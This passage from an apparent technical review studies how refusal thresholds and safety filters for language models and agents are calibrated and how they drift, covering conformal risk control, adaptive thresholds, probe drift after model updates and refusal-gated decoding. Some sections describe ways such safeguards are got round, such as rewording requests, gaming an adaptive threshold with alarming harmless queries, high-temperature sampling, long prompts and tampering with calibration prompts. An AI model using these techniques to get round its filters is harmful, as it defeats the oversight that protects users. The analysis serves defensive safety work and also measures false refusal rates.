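When many emails share a score, the threshold has to include or exclude all of them. No threshold on GPT-4o's scores gave a false positive rate close to 1%, so the conformal rule produced one with a rate of 0.1%, which missed almost half of the unwanted email. Averaging three varied runs of GPT-4o gave 105 distinct scores and raised the share of unwanted email caught to 73.2%, with a false positive rate of 0.5%.

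The conformal correction explains little of the difference between the two cutoffs, since it only reduces the number of errors allowed in 2,000 emails from 20 to 19. Claude's 4.0% is also too far above the target to be sampling error, because the validation set contained 1,705 legitimate emails. The ordinary method probably handled tied scores badly.

### Agents that operate a phone

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that tap and type on a phone. A model called the Guardian scores the risk of each proposed action. If the score is at or below the threshold, the agent takes it. Otherwise a second model, the Diagnostician, decides whether the agent should ask the user, reconsider or stop.

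With 1,075 examples and a target of 5%, the rule set a threshold of 0.952. The Guardian let the agent carry out 89.95% of proposed actions and held back the rest for review, which made the agent less useful. Harmful actions that the Guardian let through made up 2.42% of all steps.

The theory predicts a rate close to 5% if the test steps resemble the calibration steps and few of them share a score. A rate half as high suggests that one of these conditions didn't hold. The threshold was safe in this test, but the low rate isn't evidence that the method is accurate.

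The rule also doesn't weigh harm against benefit. At a threshold of 0.9, the agent would have carried out 957 actions, 20 of them harmful. At 0.952 it carried out 967, 26 of them harmful. The looser threshold added ten actions, six of them harmful, and the rule chose it only because it still met the target. Under Elkan's cost rule, an operator would accept those ten actions only if a harmful action were less bad than a needless interruption.

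Feng and colleagues say that a 1% target means no more than 1% of the agent's autonomous actions are harmful on average, but their formula divides by all proposed actions, including those held back. An agent that carried out one in ten proposed actions would meet a 5% target even if half of the actions it carried out were harmful. On 150 harmful tasks that people wrote separately from the calibration data, harmful actions were 4.37% of all steps but 5.34% of the steps the agent carried out.

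The guarantee covers the Guardian's threshold but not what the Diagnostician does next. Once the Diagnostician could release some of the rejected actions, the share of actions carried out rose to 93.30% and the harmful share rose to 5.67%, above the target. An operator who adds a step after the threshold would need to calibrate the whole system.

CORA seems to interfere little with ordinary use. On 150 harmless tasks, it called the Diagnostician in only 0.42% of steps. On 20 separate everyday tasks, the agent completed eight with CORA and six without it, but 20 tasks are too few to show a real difference.

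### Subgroups

A low overall error rate can hide a high one in a small group. If the overall limit is α, a group that makes up a share p of the requests can have an error rate as high as α/p. For example, if questions about children's medicines are 5% of a helpline's harmless requests, a false refusal rate of 1% overall could mean refusing 20% of those questions.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in agents that fill in the fields of a tool call, such as the recipient and text of an email. Fields that decide where an action goes, such as a recipient or payment account, were about 12% of all fields, so an overall limit of 1% could allow attackers to change about 8% of these fields. In one test with an overall limit of 10%, the measured rate was only 2.9%, but the system let through every one of these fields that attackers had altered.

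Calibrating each group separately solves this if every group has enough examples. Rahman and colleagues had 145 to 531 examples of the destination fields for each model, which was enough to guarantee a 1% limit. But they had at most 22 examples of credentials, such as passwords, in each division of the data. The lowest limit they could guarantee for credentials averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model, so they had to pool credentials with other high-risk fields.

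### Wrong labels

Random labelling mistakes tend to make the threshold too strict. *SCOPE* (2026) calibrated language models that judge which of two replies is better and abstain when unsure, and deliberately reversed up to 20% of the calibration labels. The true error rate stayed below the 10% target and fell as the labels got worse, but with 20% of labels reversed, many of the judges abstained almost every time. The same could happen with refusals. If 1,000 requests are labelled harmful but 20 of them are really harmless and score low, a 1% limit would allow only nine errors. The threshold would then have to fall until the system refused at least 11 of those 20.

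Systematic mistakes can be more dangerous. If labellers overlook well-disguised harmful requests, the calibration set will lack the requests that the filter is most likely to miss, and the threshold will be too loose. The formula can't detect this because it relies on the same labels.

### Users who adapt

People who want a harmful answer can reword a request until it scores below the threshold. The reworded requests no longer resemble the calibration set, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. Even if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one answer, and an attacker who learned from each refusal could do better.

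## Whether a threshold that keeps updating settles

An operator who doesn't want to rely on a single calibration can adjust the threshold after every request. The average error rate may then approach its target, and the threshold may settle. A very simple rule guarantees that the average error rate converges to the target, but the threshold never stops changing under that rule.

Most of the theory comes from forecasting, where the threshold sets the width of the predicted range. Only two systems in this section deal with refusal itself. LiSA is a filter that limits what AI agents may do. PID steering changes a model's hidden states, and its tests include one on refusal.

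### A rule that corrects itself

Suppose that every request in a stream is harmless, that the operator knows this, and that scores run from 0 to 1. The system refuses a request if its score is above the threshold T, then updates T:

T(t+1) = T(t) + η × (r(t) − α)

Here r(t) is 1 if the system refused request t and 0 if it answered, α is the target rate of false refusals, and η is the step size. A refusal raises the threshold, which makes further refusals less likely, and an answer lowers it slightly.

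Adding up the updates for N requests cancels all the thresholds in between:

T(N+1) − T(1) = η × (number of refusals − αN)

Dividing by ηN gives

refusal rate − α = (T(N+1) − T(1)) / (ηN)

The threshold can't move far from where it started. If it rises above 1, no score can exceed it, so the system answers everything and the threshold falls. If it drops below 0, the system refuses everything and the threshold rises. A threshold that starts between 0 and 1 can therefore overshoot either end by at most one step, and the distance from its starting point never exceeds 1 + η. The refusal rate must then lie within

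(1 + η) / (ηN)

of the target. With a step of 0.05, the margin is 2.1 percentage points after 1,000 requests and 0.21 points after 10,000. In other words, the number of refusals never differs from the target number by more than 21, however long the stream. At a target of 1%, the system would refuse between 79 and 121 of the first 10,000 harmless requests.

This bound holds even if the traffic changes or an adversary chooses every request, whereas conformal calibration needs exchangeable requests.

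Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the method and proved a bound of the same form. Their version adjusts a target error rate and then looks up the matching threshold among recent scores. They tested it on ranges that should contain a share's daily volatility 90% of the time. With a fixed error rate, the ranges failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive ranges still contained its volatility close to 90% of the time. They plotted four of the 12 shares they examined, choosing ones where the fixed method clearly failed, but report that the adaptive method worked well on all 12.

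Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, applied the update directly to the threshold, as in the rule above. They also added a second model that forecasts the next scores, to anticipate errors. In ten weeks of California's winter COVID-19 wave of 2020–21, the number of deaths fell outside the ranges from the forecast that US health officials used eight times, and outside the corrected ranges three times. A homework tool whose traffic changes every evening might benefit from a similar forecast, though nobody in these studies tried it on refusals.

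### Why the threshold keeps moving

With a target refusal rate of 1% and a step of 0.05, each refusal raises the threshold by 0.0495 and each answer lowers it by 0.0005, so it takes 99 answers to cancel one refusal. The threshold never stays at one value, because every request raises or lowers it.

These movements can let harmful requests through. Suppose the scores of harmless requests are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that the right threshold is 0.99. A refusal at that threshold raises it to 1.0395, and the system then can't refuse any of the next 80 requests. It will answer any harmful request among them, whatever its score.

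A user could also open such a gap on purpose by sending harmless questions that sound increasingly alarming, waiting for the threshold to rise, and then asking for something harmful. Eight refusals in a row would raise a threshold of 0.6 to 0.996, and the false refusal rate would still meet its guarantee.

The guarantee also holds regardless of how well the score separates harmful requests from harmless ones. If the scores were random numbers, the rule would still refuse about 1% of harmless requests, but it would also catch only about 1% of harmful ones.

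*Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that a fixed step prevents the threshold from settling even when the requests are independent draws from unchanging traffic. For refusal, this means the threshold will keep returning both to levels where the system refuses nothing and to levels where it refuses everything. In the example above, refusing nothing is routine, but refusing everything is only a theoretical possibility, because the threshold would need at least 2,000 answers to fall from about 1 to 0, and refusals would become increasingly likely as it fell.

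### Fixed and shrinking steps

A small fixed step reduces these swings but also slows the response to change. Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 in their tests, and their analysis suggests using a larger one where conditions change faster. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) describes the same trade-off. After a sudden change, aggressive settings restore the target rate quickly but may oscillate, while slow ones can leave the error rate too high for a long time. The paper therefore runs several controllers with different settings and combines them.

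Another solution is to shrink the step as evidence accumulates. *A Stochastic Approximation Method* (Robbins and Monro, 1951) does this to find the level at which a noisy experiment gives a chosen average result. One of its cases is almost exactly the threshold problem. An experimenter wants to find the level below which a chosen share of a hidden quantity's values fall, but sees only whether each trial produced a response, as in tests of doses on living things. After the nth trial, the procedure moves the level up or down by a step proportional to 1/n.

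For the threshold to converge on independent requests from unchanging traffic, the steps have to meet two conditions:

- Their sum must be infinite, so that the threshold can reach the right value from any starting point.
- The sum of their squares must be finite, so that the random movements die away.

Steps of 1/t meet both conditions, and so do steps of 1/t^0.6, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates used in their experiments. Their proof also requires that only one threshold gives the target rate. The refusal rate converges too if the scores vary continuously. That condition fails for a model that gives only ten distinct scores, as GPT-4o did in tests by Bista and colleagues. The threshold could then settle at one of the ten scores but keep crossing it by tiny amounts, making the refusal rate jump between two values.

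Shrinking steps weaken the guarantee for traffic that does change. The margin becomes (1 + η₁)/(η_N × N), where η₁ is the first step and η_N the latest. With steps of 1/t, the margin is always 2, which is no guarantee for a rate between 0 and 1. Steps of 1/t^0.6 shrink slowly enough for the margin to keep falling as N grows.

The table compares four choices for a target of 1%. The last column gives the number of harmless requests the system would have to answer in a row, starting after request 10,000, to lower a threshold by 0.2.

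| Step | Margin after 1,000 requests | Margin after 10,000 requests | Rise after a refusal | Answers needed to fall by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 points | 0.03 points | 0.495 | 40 |
| 0.05 | 2.1 points | 0.21 points | 0.0495 | 400 |
| 0.005 | 20 points | 2.0 points | 0.00495 | 4,000 |
| 1/t^0.6 | 13 points | 5.0 points | 0.004 at request 10,000 | about 5,800 |

A tight bound on the average is a poor reason to choose a step size. The largest step has the tightest bound, but it would be the worst to use because a single refusal would move the threshold by half the scale.

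The last column shows the drawback of shrinking steps when conditions change. If the scores of all requests fell by 0.2, perhaps because users began phrasing things differently, the old threshold would be 0.2 too high, and the system would answer harmful requests it used to refuse until the threshold came down. With a low target rate, the threshold falls much more slowly than it rises. A threshold that is 0.2 too low recovers after only about 4 refusals beyond the target number if the step is fixed at 0.05. With the shrunken step, it needs about 50.

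An operator can enlarge the step again after a suspected change. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates extend their bound to this case, and it still shrinks towards zero if the enlargements are rare enough and the steps don't become too small in between. But the operator has to notice the change first. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) adapts to the size of the shifts as they occur, so it doesn't rely on a known rate of change. Its guarantee over short periods also drops two other assumptions of Gibbs and Candès' original result, one of which is that the forecasting model is never refitted.

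### A misleading average

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates compared a fixed step of 0.05 with steps of 1/t^0.6 on records of electricity demand in New South Wales and on 45,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image classifiers. The target error rate was 10%. At each point they used held-out data to estimate the current threshold's error rate.

The long-run averages quickly converged to the target with both fixed and shrinking steps and were indistinguishable. The rate at each moment was much steadier with shrinking steps. With the fixed step, it kept oscillating even on the photographs, which were in random order and so had no trend.

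An average over the latest 1,000 cases gave the opposite impression, because it varied less with the fixed step. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates attribute this to overcorrection. After a chance run of errors, the fixed step makes the next prediction so cautious that it can't be wrong, which brings the recent average back toward its target. An operator who watched only the recent rate of false refusals would probably be misled in the same way into preferring the fixed step. Applying each day's threshold to a held-out set of labelled requests would reveal the swings.

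### Missing feedback

The rule depends on information about which requests were harmless, but a refusal rarely produces evidence of whether it was right. If a poisons helpline's model refuses a caller's question, the caller may hang up, and the log will contain the question and the refusal but not what the caller wanted. Answers can be just as uninformative, because harm usually happens later and elsewhere.

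Updating only on the cases the operator discovers can badly distort the result. Suppose the operator learns of every harmless request the system answers but only a tenth of those it refuses. The rule would adjust the threshold until false refusals made up 1% of those known cases, but the true rate would then be about 9.2%.

Random checks can correct this. If a reviewer examines each refusal with a probability of 10%, the update for each false refusal found can be made ten times as large, so that on average the threshold moves as it would with complete feedback. The checks have to be random. Complaints can't replace them, because people who wanted something harmful and got it have no reason to complain.

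### Random checks on a model's answers

*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) uses this correction to decide which of a model's answers are correct. This problem has the same form as setting a refusal threshold, though the paper doesn't address refusal. Accepting a wrong answer corresponds to a false compliance, and rejecting a right one to a false refusal.

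Their system, OMVV, works as follows:

1. It selects one of several cheap verifiers, which are models that score how likely an answer is to be correct. It then combines the score with a measure of how many of the model's other answers to the same question agree.
2. It accepts answers above an upper threshold and rejects answers at or below a lower one.
3. It sends answers between the two thresholds to an expensive but reliable check.
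4. It also checks a random share of the answers it has already accepted or rejected. These checks supply feedback but don't change the decision.
5. After each check, it updates the thresholds of the verifier it used.

When a check finds that an answer was wrong, the upper threshold changes by

η × (a − α) / q

where a is 1 if the system had accepted the answer and 0 otherwise, α is the target rate of false acceptance, and q was the probability of checking that answer. The lower threshold has a matching update for answers that turn out to be right. A further rule stops the two thresholds from crossing.

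Hajihashemi and Shen prove that both thresholds always stay between −η/q and 1 + η/q, where q is now the smallest checking probability. The argument is the same as for the simple rule. A threshold beyond the range of the scores can only move back. They then show that, for a single verifier and with probability at least 1 − δ, the false-acceptance rate exceeds its target by no more than

(1 + 2η/q)/(ηN) + √(2 ln(4/δ)/(Nq)) + ln(4/δ)/(3Nq)

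where N is the number of wrong answers in the stream. The first term comes from the limited range of the threshold. The other two allow for bad luck in which answers the system happens to check.

The allowance for luck widens the margin considerably. With a step of 0.05, a 10% chance of checking and 90% confidence, the margin is about 9 percentage points after 10,000 wrong answers, compared with 0.21 points for the simple rule with complete feedback. If 1% of an operator's requests are harmful, 100,000 requests contain only 1,000 harmful ones. The margin on false compliances would then be about 32 points, which is too wide to be useful for a target of 1%.

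The thresholds can also stay within bounds without settling, because the step is fixed and dividing by q makes some movements very large. At a target of 1% with the same step and checking rate, finding one wrongly accepted answer would raise the upper threshold by 0.495.

In experiments, OMVV did much better than its guarantee requires. GPT-4o-mini wrote five answers to each question, and two small Qwen models served as the low-compute verifiers. The stream alternated between blocks of easy and hard questions. Hajihashemi and Shen set both error targets at 20% and compared OMVV with single-verifier systems that also adjusted their thresholds.

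| Task | Wrong answers accepted, 1.5B verifier | Wrong answers accepted, 3B verifier | Wrong answers accepted, OMVV | Right answers rejected, OMVV | Answers checked, OMVV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 76.6% | 58.5% | 16.5% | 19.2% | 19.5% |
| Zebra Logic | 55.6% | 83.6% | 18.4% | 19.8% | 24.6% |
| TriviaQA | 40.3% | 32.5% | 19.9% | 19.9% | 16.5% |
| DeepMind Mathematics | 48.1% | 25.6% | 13.8% | 11.1% | 14.9% |

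On all four tasks, OMVV met both targets, while the systems with one verifier accepted too many wrong answers. On MATH, OMVV still met both targets when the difficulty changed with every question. Some of its advantage probably comes from the agreement measure, because the verifiers gave high scores even to wrong answers on MATH.

The streams contained only 1,000 to 3,000 answers, too few for the guarantee to explain such low error rates. A 20% target is also far looser than most operators would accept for harmful requests. In two of the tasks, a program could check answers exactly, whereas reviewers often disagree about whether a refusal was right.

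### Learning from reported mistakes

*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) handles scarce feedback by turning reported mistakes into written guidance, rather than adjusting a number after each one. Its filter decides whether to allow or refuse what an AI agent is about to do, such as sharing a client's details with a colleague. The model behind the filter stays fixed, and LiSA adds the relevant parts of the guidance to its prompt.

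At the end of each day, a larger model summarises the new reports as broad policies. One policy might be that professionals in confidential roles may still share public information. Where similar cases have different correct labels, LiSA also writes narrower local rules. For example, one rule lets coworkers share information for routine coordination, but not a client's insurance details without a clear need.

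Broad policies based on a few reports could easily be wrong, so LiSA uses one only after enough cases have supported it. If s cases support a policy and c contradict it, LiSA represents the policy's accuracy with the distribution

Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

and takes the value that the accuracy has only a 5% chance of falling below. The policy enters the prompt if this value is at least 0.55 by default. This is a threshold on confidence in a piece of guidance, and it doesn't say how harmful a request must be before the filter refuses it.

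The cutoff is stricter than it looks, because even a policy with no contradictions needs five supporting cases before LiSA will use it. With no contradictions, the value compared with the cutoff is 0.05^(1/(s + 1)) after s supporting cases, which is 0.22 for one case, 0.549 for four and 0.61 for five. A policy with one contradiction needs about seven supporting cases, and one with five contradictions needs about 15.

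Kim and colleagues simulated deployments on two privacy benchmarks and AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents. The privacy simulations ran for ten days with 50 requests a day, and AgentHarm for five days with 60. LiSA received the correct label only for requests it had got wrong. In some runs, the researchers reversed a share of those labels at random to imitate mistaken users. The table gives the average final macro-F1 on separate test cases, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the filter. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for allowing and refusing.

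| Method | Correct labels | 10% reversed | 20% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed filter | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| AGrail, an updated checklist | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.832 |
| Synapse, retrieval of similar past cases | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| ReasoningBank, broad policies only | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

With a fifth of the labels reversed, LiSA kept more than two-thirds of its improvement over the fixed filter, while ReasoningBank kept about a third. The confidence test accounts for much of this difference. Without it, LiSA's score fell to 0.854. A simpler test based on the share of supporting cases gave 0.883, because it gave as much weight to a policy with one supporting case as to one with many.

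With correct labels, removing the confidence test hardly changed the average score, but made results vary about twice as much between runs. The local rules contributed more to the average, which fell to 0.931 without them. This fits the sceptics' view that correcting some errors requires finer distinctions.

The simulation was easier than a real deployment in two ways. It reported every mistake, including harmful actions the filter had allowed, which users would often miss or choose not to report. It also reversed labels at random. If users complained mainly about refusals, their complaints would reinforce one another, and a policy that wrongly allowed something could quickly have five supporting cases.

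Kim and colleagues didn't prove that the filter's decisions settle, and ten days is too short to show it. Their formal results cover separate parts of the method, but not the loop in which each day's policies affect the next day's mistakes. LiSA lets an operator set different cutoffs for policies that favour refusing and policies that favour allowing. This looks like a way to adjust the balance between wrongly refusing and wrongly allowing, but the researchers say they have not shown that it gives reliable control.

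### Settling from layer to layer

Steering raises a different question, which is whether the gap between the steered hidden states and the states the operator wants settles over successive layers as a model processes one input. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) analyse this gap in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* using control theory, the mathematics behind devices such as thermostats.

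Let e(k) be the average gap at layer k. If steering adds a correction u(k), the gap at the next layer is approximately

e(k+1) = A(k) × (e(k) − u(k)) + w(k)

where A(k) describes how the layer transforms small changes. The disturbance w(k) is what the layer adds to the gap because it treats individual prompts differently.

Nguyen and colleagues show that common steering methods, including Arditi and colleagues' removal of the refusal direction, are forms of proportional control, in which the correction is a fixed multiple of the gap between the target and the current value. The correction shrinks as the gap does, so it can't fully cancel a constant disturbance.

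Suppose, for example, that each quantity is a single number, A is 1, the disturbance is 1 at every layer, and the correction is half the gap. A gap of 4 becomes 3, then 2.5, then 2.25, and approaches 2. At a gap of 2, the correction removes 1 and the disturbance adds 1, so the gap stays the same.

PID steering adds two terms, giving

u(k) = K_p × e(k) + K_i × (sum of earlier gaps) + K_d × (e(k) − e(k−1))

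The middle term, the integral, grows as long as a gap remains, so it can supply a correction even when the current gap is zero. With K_i at 0.1 and K_d at 0, the gap in the example falls from 4 to about zero by the sixth layer, then overshoots to about −0.26 before returning to zero. The last term, the derivative, depends on how fast the gap is changing and reduces the overshoot.

The integral term can't remove every error, because a layer may add a disturbance in a direction that no change to its input could produce. Nguyen and colleagues measured the component of the gap along its original direction in a randomly initialised model with 150 layers and in Qwen2.5-3B. Proportional control left a steady error. Adding the integral term removed that error but caused a large overshoot, which the derivative term reduced.

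The simple threshold rule already contains an integral term. As Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani point out, its threshold equals the starting value plus η times the accumulated excess of refusals, although they call the rule proportional control. This accumulation is why the rule's average error can't persist and why a long run of errors in one direction takes time to undo.

PID steering cut the share of toxic outputs from Llama 3 8B from 5.8% to 0.7% in tests that didn't involve refusal. The best method without the extra terms cut it to 1.2%. With PID steering, the model's accuracy on MMLU fell from 65.3% to 64.5%. In a separate test, PID steering was somewhat more effective than ordinary steering at changing refusal.

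The refusal threshold can still be wrong after the steady error is removed. Nguyen and colleagues calculate the corrections in advance from the average hidden states of two sets of training prompts, then apply the same vectors to every request. The controller gets no information about whether a refusal was right, so it can bring the hidden states exactly to their target and still leave a helpline with too many false refusals.

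## Whether a threshold stays right when inputs or the model change

A poisons helpline might set a threshold, confirm that it refuses 1% of harmless questions, and then leave it alone, since continuous updating needs feedback that the helpline may not have. The developer may then release a new version of the model, the helpline may change a setting, or callers may start pasting in whole medical records. Any of these can change the scores, and the old threshold will then refuse a different share of requests.

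### A new model under an old probe

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim measured how model updates affect filters that read a model's hidden states. They trained a linear probe for each model on harmful and harmless prompts, and set a threshold that flagged 1% of a separate harmless set. They then replaced the model with its successor but kept the old probe and threshold. They made 18 comparisons over 16 public updates, all to open models with at most 9 billion weights.

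The worst case was updating Mistral 7B from a base model to a chat model. False alarms rose from 1.01% to 15.12% of harmless prompts, while AUROC fell by only 0.0058, from 0.917 to 0.911, which was its largest change in any of the 18 comparisons.

The updated filter also caught 79.1% of harmful prompts, up from 39.6%. These rates imply that c fell from about 1.3 to 0.1 and d' from about 2.1 to 1.8, so the update had much the same effect as lowering the threshold.

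The opposite happened when Mistral 7B Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2. The false alarm rate fell to about a twentieth of what it had been, and the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. AUROC again hardly changed. Missed harmful prompts are harder to notice than false alarms because they draw few complaints.

Shire and Kim ran the comparisons in two phases. False alarms at least doubled in eight of the nine comparisons in the first phase. In the second phase, they doubled in two comparisons and fell by more than half in one.

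Shire and Kim warn against concluding that the second kind of update is safer. The first phase began with base models and gave every model plain text, while the second mostly covered updates between chat models, which received their usual chat templates. The researchers also chose the second set of updates, but not the first, by a rule fixed in advance. The count also depended on how the probe read the prompt. When it used only the last template token instead of an average over the user's message, no false-alarm rate in the second phase doubled, and two rates that hadn't fallen much under averaging fell by at least half.

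Training meant to make a model safer can raise a filter's false alarms more than general training does. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the Mistral base model for 25 steps on different data. At the worst layer, false alarms rose to 1.6 times the target after training on general instructions and to 21 times after training on safety preferences. They suspect that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side the probe treats as harmful, but they haven't shown this. They also trained each version only once.

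### A shift and a change of spread

Adding the same amount to every score leaves AUROC unchanged because it preserves the scores' order. But if an update adds 1 to every score, every harmless prompt that was less than 1 below the threshold is now above it.

In the worked example, with the threshold at 2.33, adding 1 to every score raises false refusals from about 1% to 9.2% and the share of harmful requests refused from 37% to 75%. AUROC stays at 0.92.

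Updates can also change how spread out the scores are. Shire and Kim's two-moment model allows for both effects. If the harmless scores had mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ after it, the model converts an old score s to

s' = μ₁ + (s − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

If the mean score rises from 0 to 1 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2, a harmless request that scored 1.2 would score 1 + 1.2 × 1.2 = 2.44, which is above the threshold. The table shows how different changes would affect the false refusal rate.

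| Mean after update | Standard deviation after update | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 0 | 1.2 | 2.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 9.2% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 13.4% |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.2% |

Shire and Kim predicted that the two-moment model would account for most of the changes in the second phase. Across 63 combinations of update and layer, it matched the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of cases, compared with 73.0% for a model with a shift but no change of spread. Many of these rates had barely changed, which made them easy to match. Among the 22 that had changed more, the two-moment model matched 77.3% and the shift-only model 40.9%. The two-moment model can explain changes but not forecast them, because it needs the mean and standard deviation after the update.

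The same shift multiplies the false refusal rate by more when the target is stricter. In the example, a shift of 1 multiplies a 1% rate by about nine but a 5% rate by only about five. The Mistral base model's update multiplied false alarms by about 17 at a 1% target and about 5 at a 5% target. The looser target still isn't safer, because the shift in the example adds about 21 percentage points of false refusals at 5% and only 8 at 1%.

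### Checking after an update

Recalculating AUROC on a new model will probably not reveal that a threshold's false-alarm rate has changed. Shire and Kim tested a rule, based on a published benchmark, that flags an update if AUROC drops by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70. They applied it to 156 combinations of update and layer from the first phase, and counted a threshold as damaged if its false-alarm rate had at least doubled or fallen by at least half. The rule flagged only 1.9% of the damaged cases.

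They then tried a check that needs only the harmless prompts originally used to set the threshold. The operator runs these prompts through the new model and calculates the mean and standard deviation of their scores. If Q(x) is the share of a normal curve above x, and T is the threshold, the estimated change in the false-alarm rate is

Q((T − μ₁)/σ₁) / Q((T − μ₀)/σ₀)

The check raises an alarm if this ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. With a new mean of 1 and standard deviation of 1.2, the ratio is about 13.5. Instead of using the normal curve, an operator can also count how many stored prompts now reach the threshold. The table compares these checks with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks for any difference between the old and new score distributions.

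| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated false-alarm rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The direct count works about as well as the estimate and is easier to explain. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects slightly more of the damage, but it also flags almost half of the harmless updates, because scores can change without many prompts crossing the threshold.

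Comparing the old and new hidden states isn't a reliable way to tell whether a threshold still works. Between the Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 base models, similarity was at least 0.993 by a standard measure, where 1 is a perfect match, yet false alarms roughly tripled.

An acceptable overall rate can also hide a problem with requests that only sound dangerous. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, false alarms on the main harmless set rose by 17%, but the filter flagged XSTest's safe prompts more than twice as often as before. A helpline should therefore include its callers' alarming but legitimate questions among the stored prompts and check them separately.

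### Setting the threshold again

If the rate has changed, the operator can score the stored harmless prompts with the new model and choose a new 1% threshold, without new labels or retraining the probe. In all nine first-phase comparisons, this brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. The operator needs the prompts themselves, not just their old scores, and the prompts must resemble the operator's harmless traffic. If they are exchangeable with that traffic, the operator could also use the conformal correction to get a guarantee on the false-alarm rate.

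Resetting the threshold after a model update doesn't restore the old detection rate. On one of the two data sets, the Mistral filter caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after it with the new threshold. If an update makes harmful and harmless prompts harder to separate, the operator would have to retrain the probe to regain the lost detections.

Setting a new threshold from live traffic is riskier than setting it from stored harmless prompts, because live traffic contains an unknown share of harmful requests. Shire and Kim tested a method that keeps the threshold at the same rank among unlabelled prompts. When the harmful share rose from 1% to 5% around the time of the update, the new threshold was too high, and the filter caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts.

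The stored prompts also need protection from tampering, since anyone who can alter them can influence the new threshold. Keeping some labelled harmful prompts private also helps. When the researchers simulated updates by someone trying to weaken the filter, such a set revealed losses that neither the AUROC rule nor the estimated false-alarm rate had detected. They designed this check after seeing the attack results, so it still needs a fresh test.

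### High temperature

A threshold can move even if the model and the requests stay the same, because operators can change how software picks each token. For example, they use high temperatures to get more varied text in fiction. Raising the temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. If a model gives a refusal's first word a probability of 90% and an answer's first word 10%, a temperature of 2 changes these to 75% and 25%. The software takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1.

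Howard, Su and colleagues (*Refusal-Gated Decoding*, 2026) measured how temperature affects refusals in seven open models, using 2,650 prompts. They first identified the prompts each model refused under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. At a temperature of 2, the models still refused 91.9% of these prompts on average. The lowest rate was 84.0%, for Qwen3.8-27B on a set that included jailbreaks.

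Over ten attempts, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent reply that wasn't a refusal. If every refusal had the same 8% chance of failing on each attempt, the figure would be about 57%. The failures therefore seem concentrated on certain prompts, probably those close to the threshold.

Howard and colleagues' method keeps the greedy refusals and leaves other replies random:

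1. The model starts a greedy reply. After each token, software compares the text with a list of typical openings of refusals.
2. As soon as the text no longer fits any of these openings, the software discards it and samples a new reply at the high temperature.
3. If the text still fits when the reply is complete, the user receives this greedy refusal.

With this gate, the models kept 98.3% of their refusals, and the share of prompts with at least one failure in ten attempts fell to between 1.5% and 11.9%. At least 98.1% of the prompts that a model didn't refuse under greedy decoding still got an ordinary high-temperature reply. The typical delay for these prompts rose by 2% to 4%, because most answers stop resembling a refusal within a few tokens.

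The gate works because models word their refusals so similarly. On one set of harmful prompts, 87 of Qwen2.5-7B's 91 greedy refusals began with "I'm sorry, but I". The gate fails mostly when a model words a refusal unusually. It missed 20% of Qwen2.5-7B's greedy refusals across the three test sets, although the model still refused most of those prompts when it sampled a new reply.

The gate from Howard and colleagues holds the threshold near its position under greedy decoding, so an operator should first set and test the threshold with greedy decoding. The gate is not meant to improve the model's judgement. It preserves false refusals along with justified ones, and adds no protection against a harmful prompt that the model would answer under greedy decoding.

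### Inputs unlike the test data

Changes in the requests can do more damage than a change of model, because they can affect the ranking as well as the cutoff. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe Google DeepMind's attempts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using probes on the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They chose each probe's threshold on validation data to minimise a weighted error. Because attacks are very rare, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack.

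They then tested the probes on inputs that differed from the validation data. Length was the hardest change for many probes. The validation data contained no long prompts. The long test prompts included whole code repositories, and the ordinary long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table shows error rates for several probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
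|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

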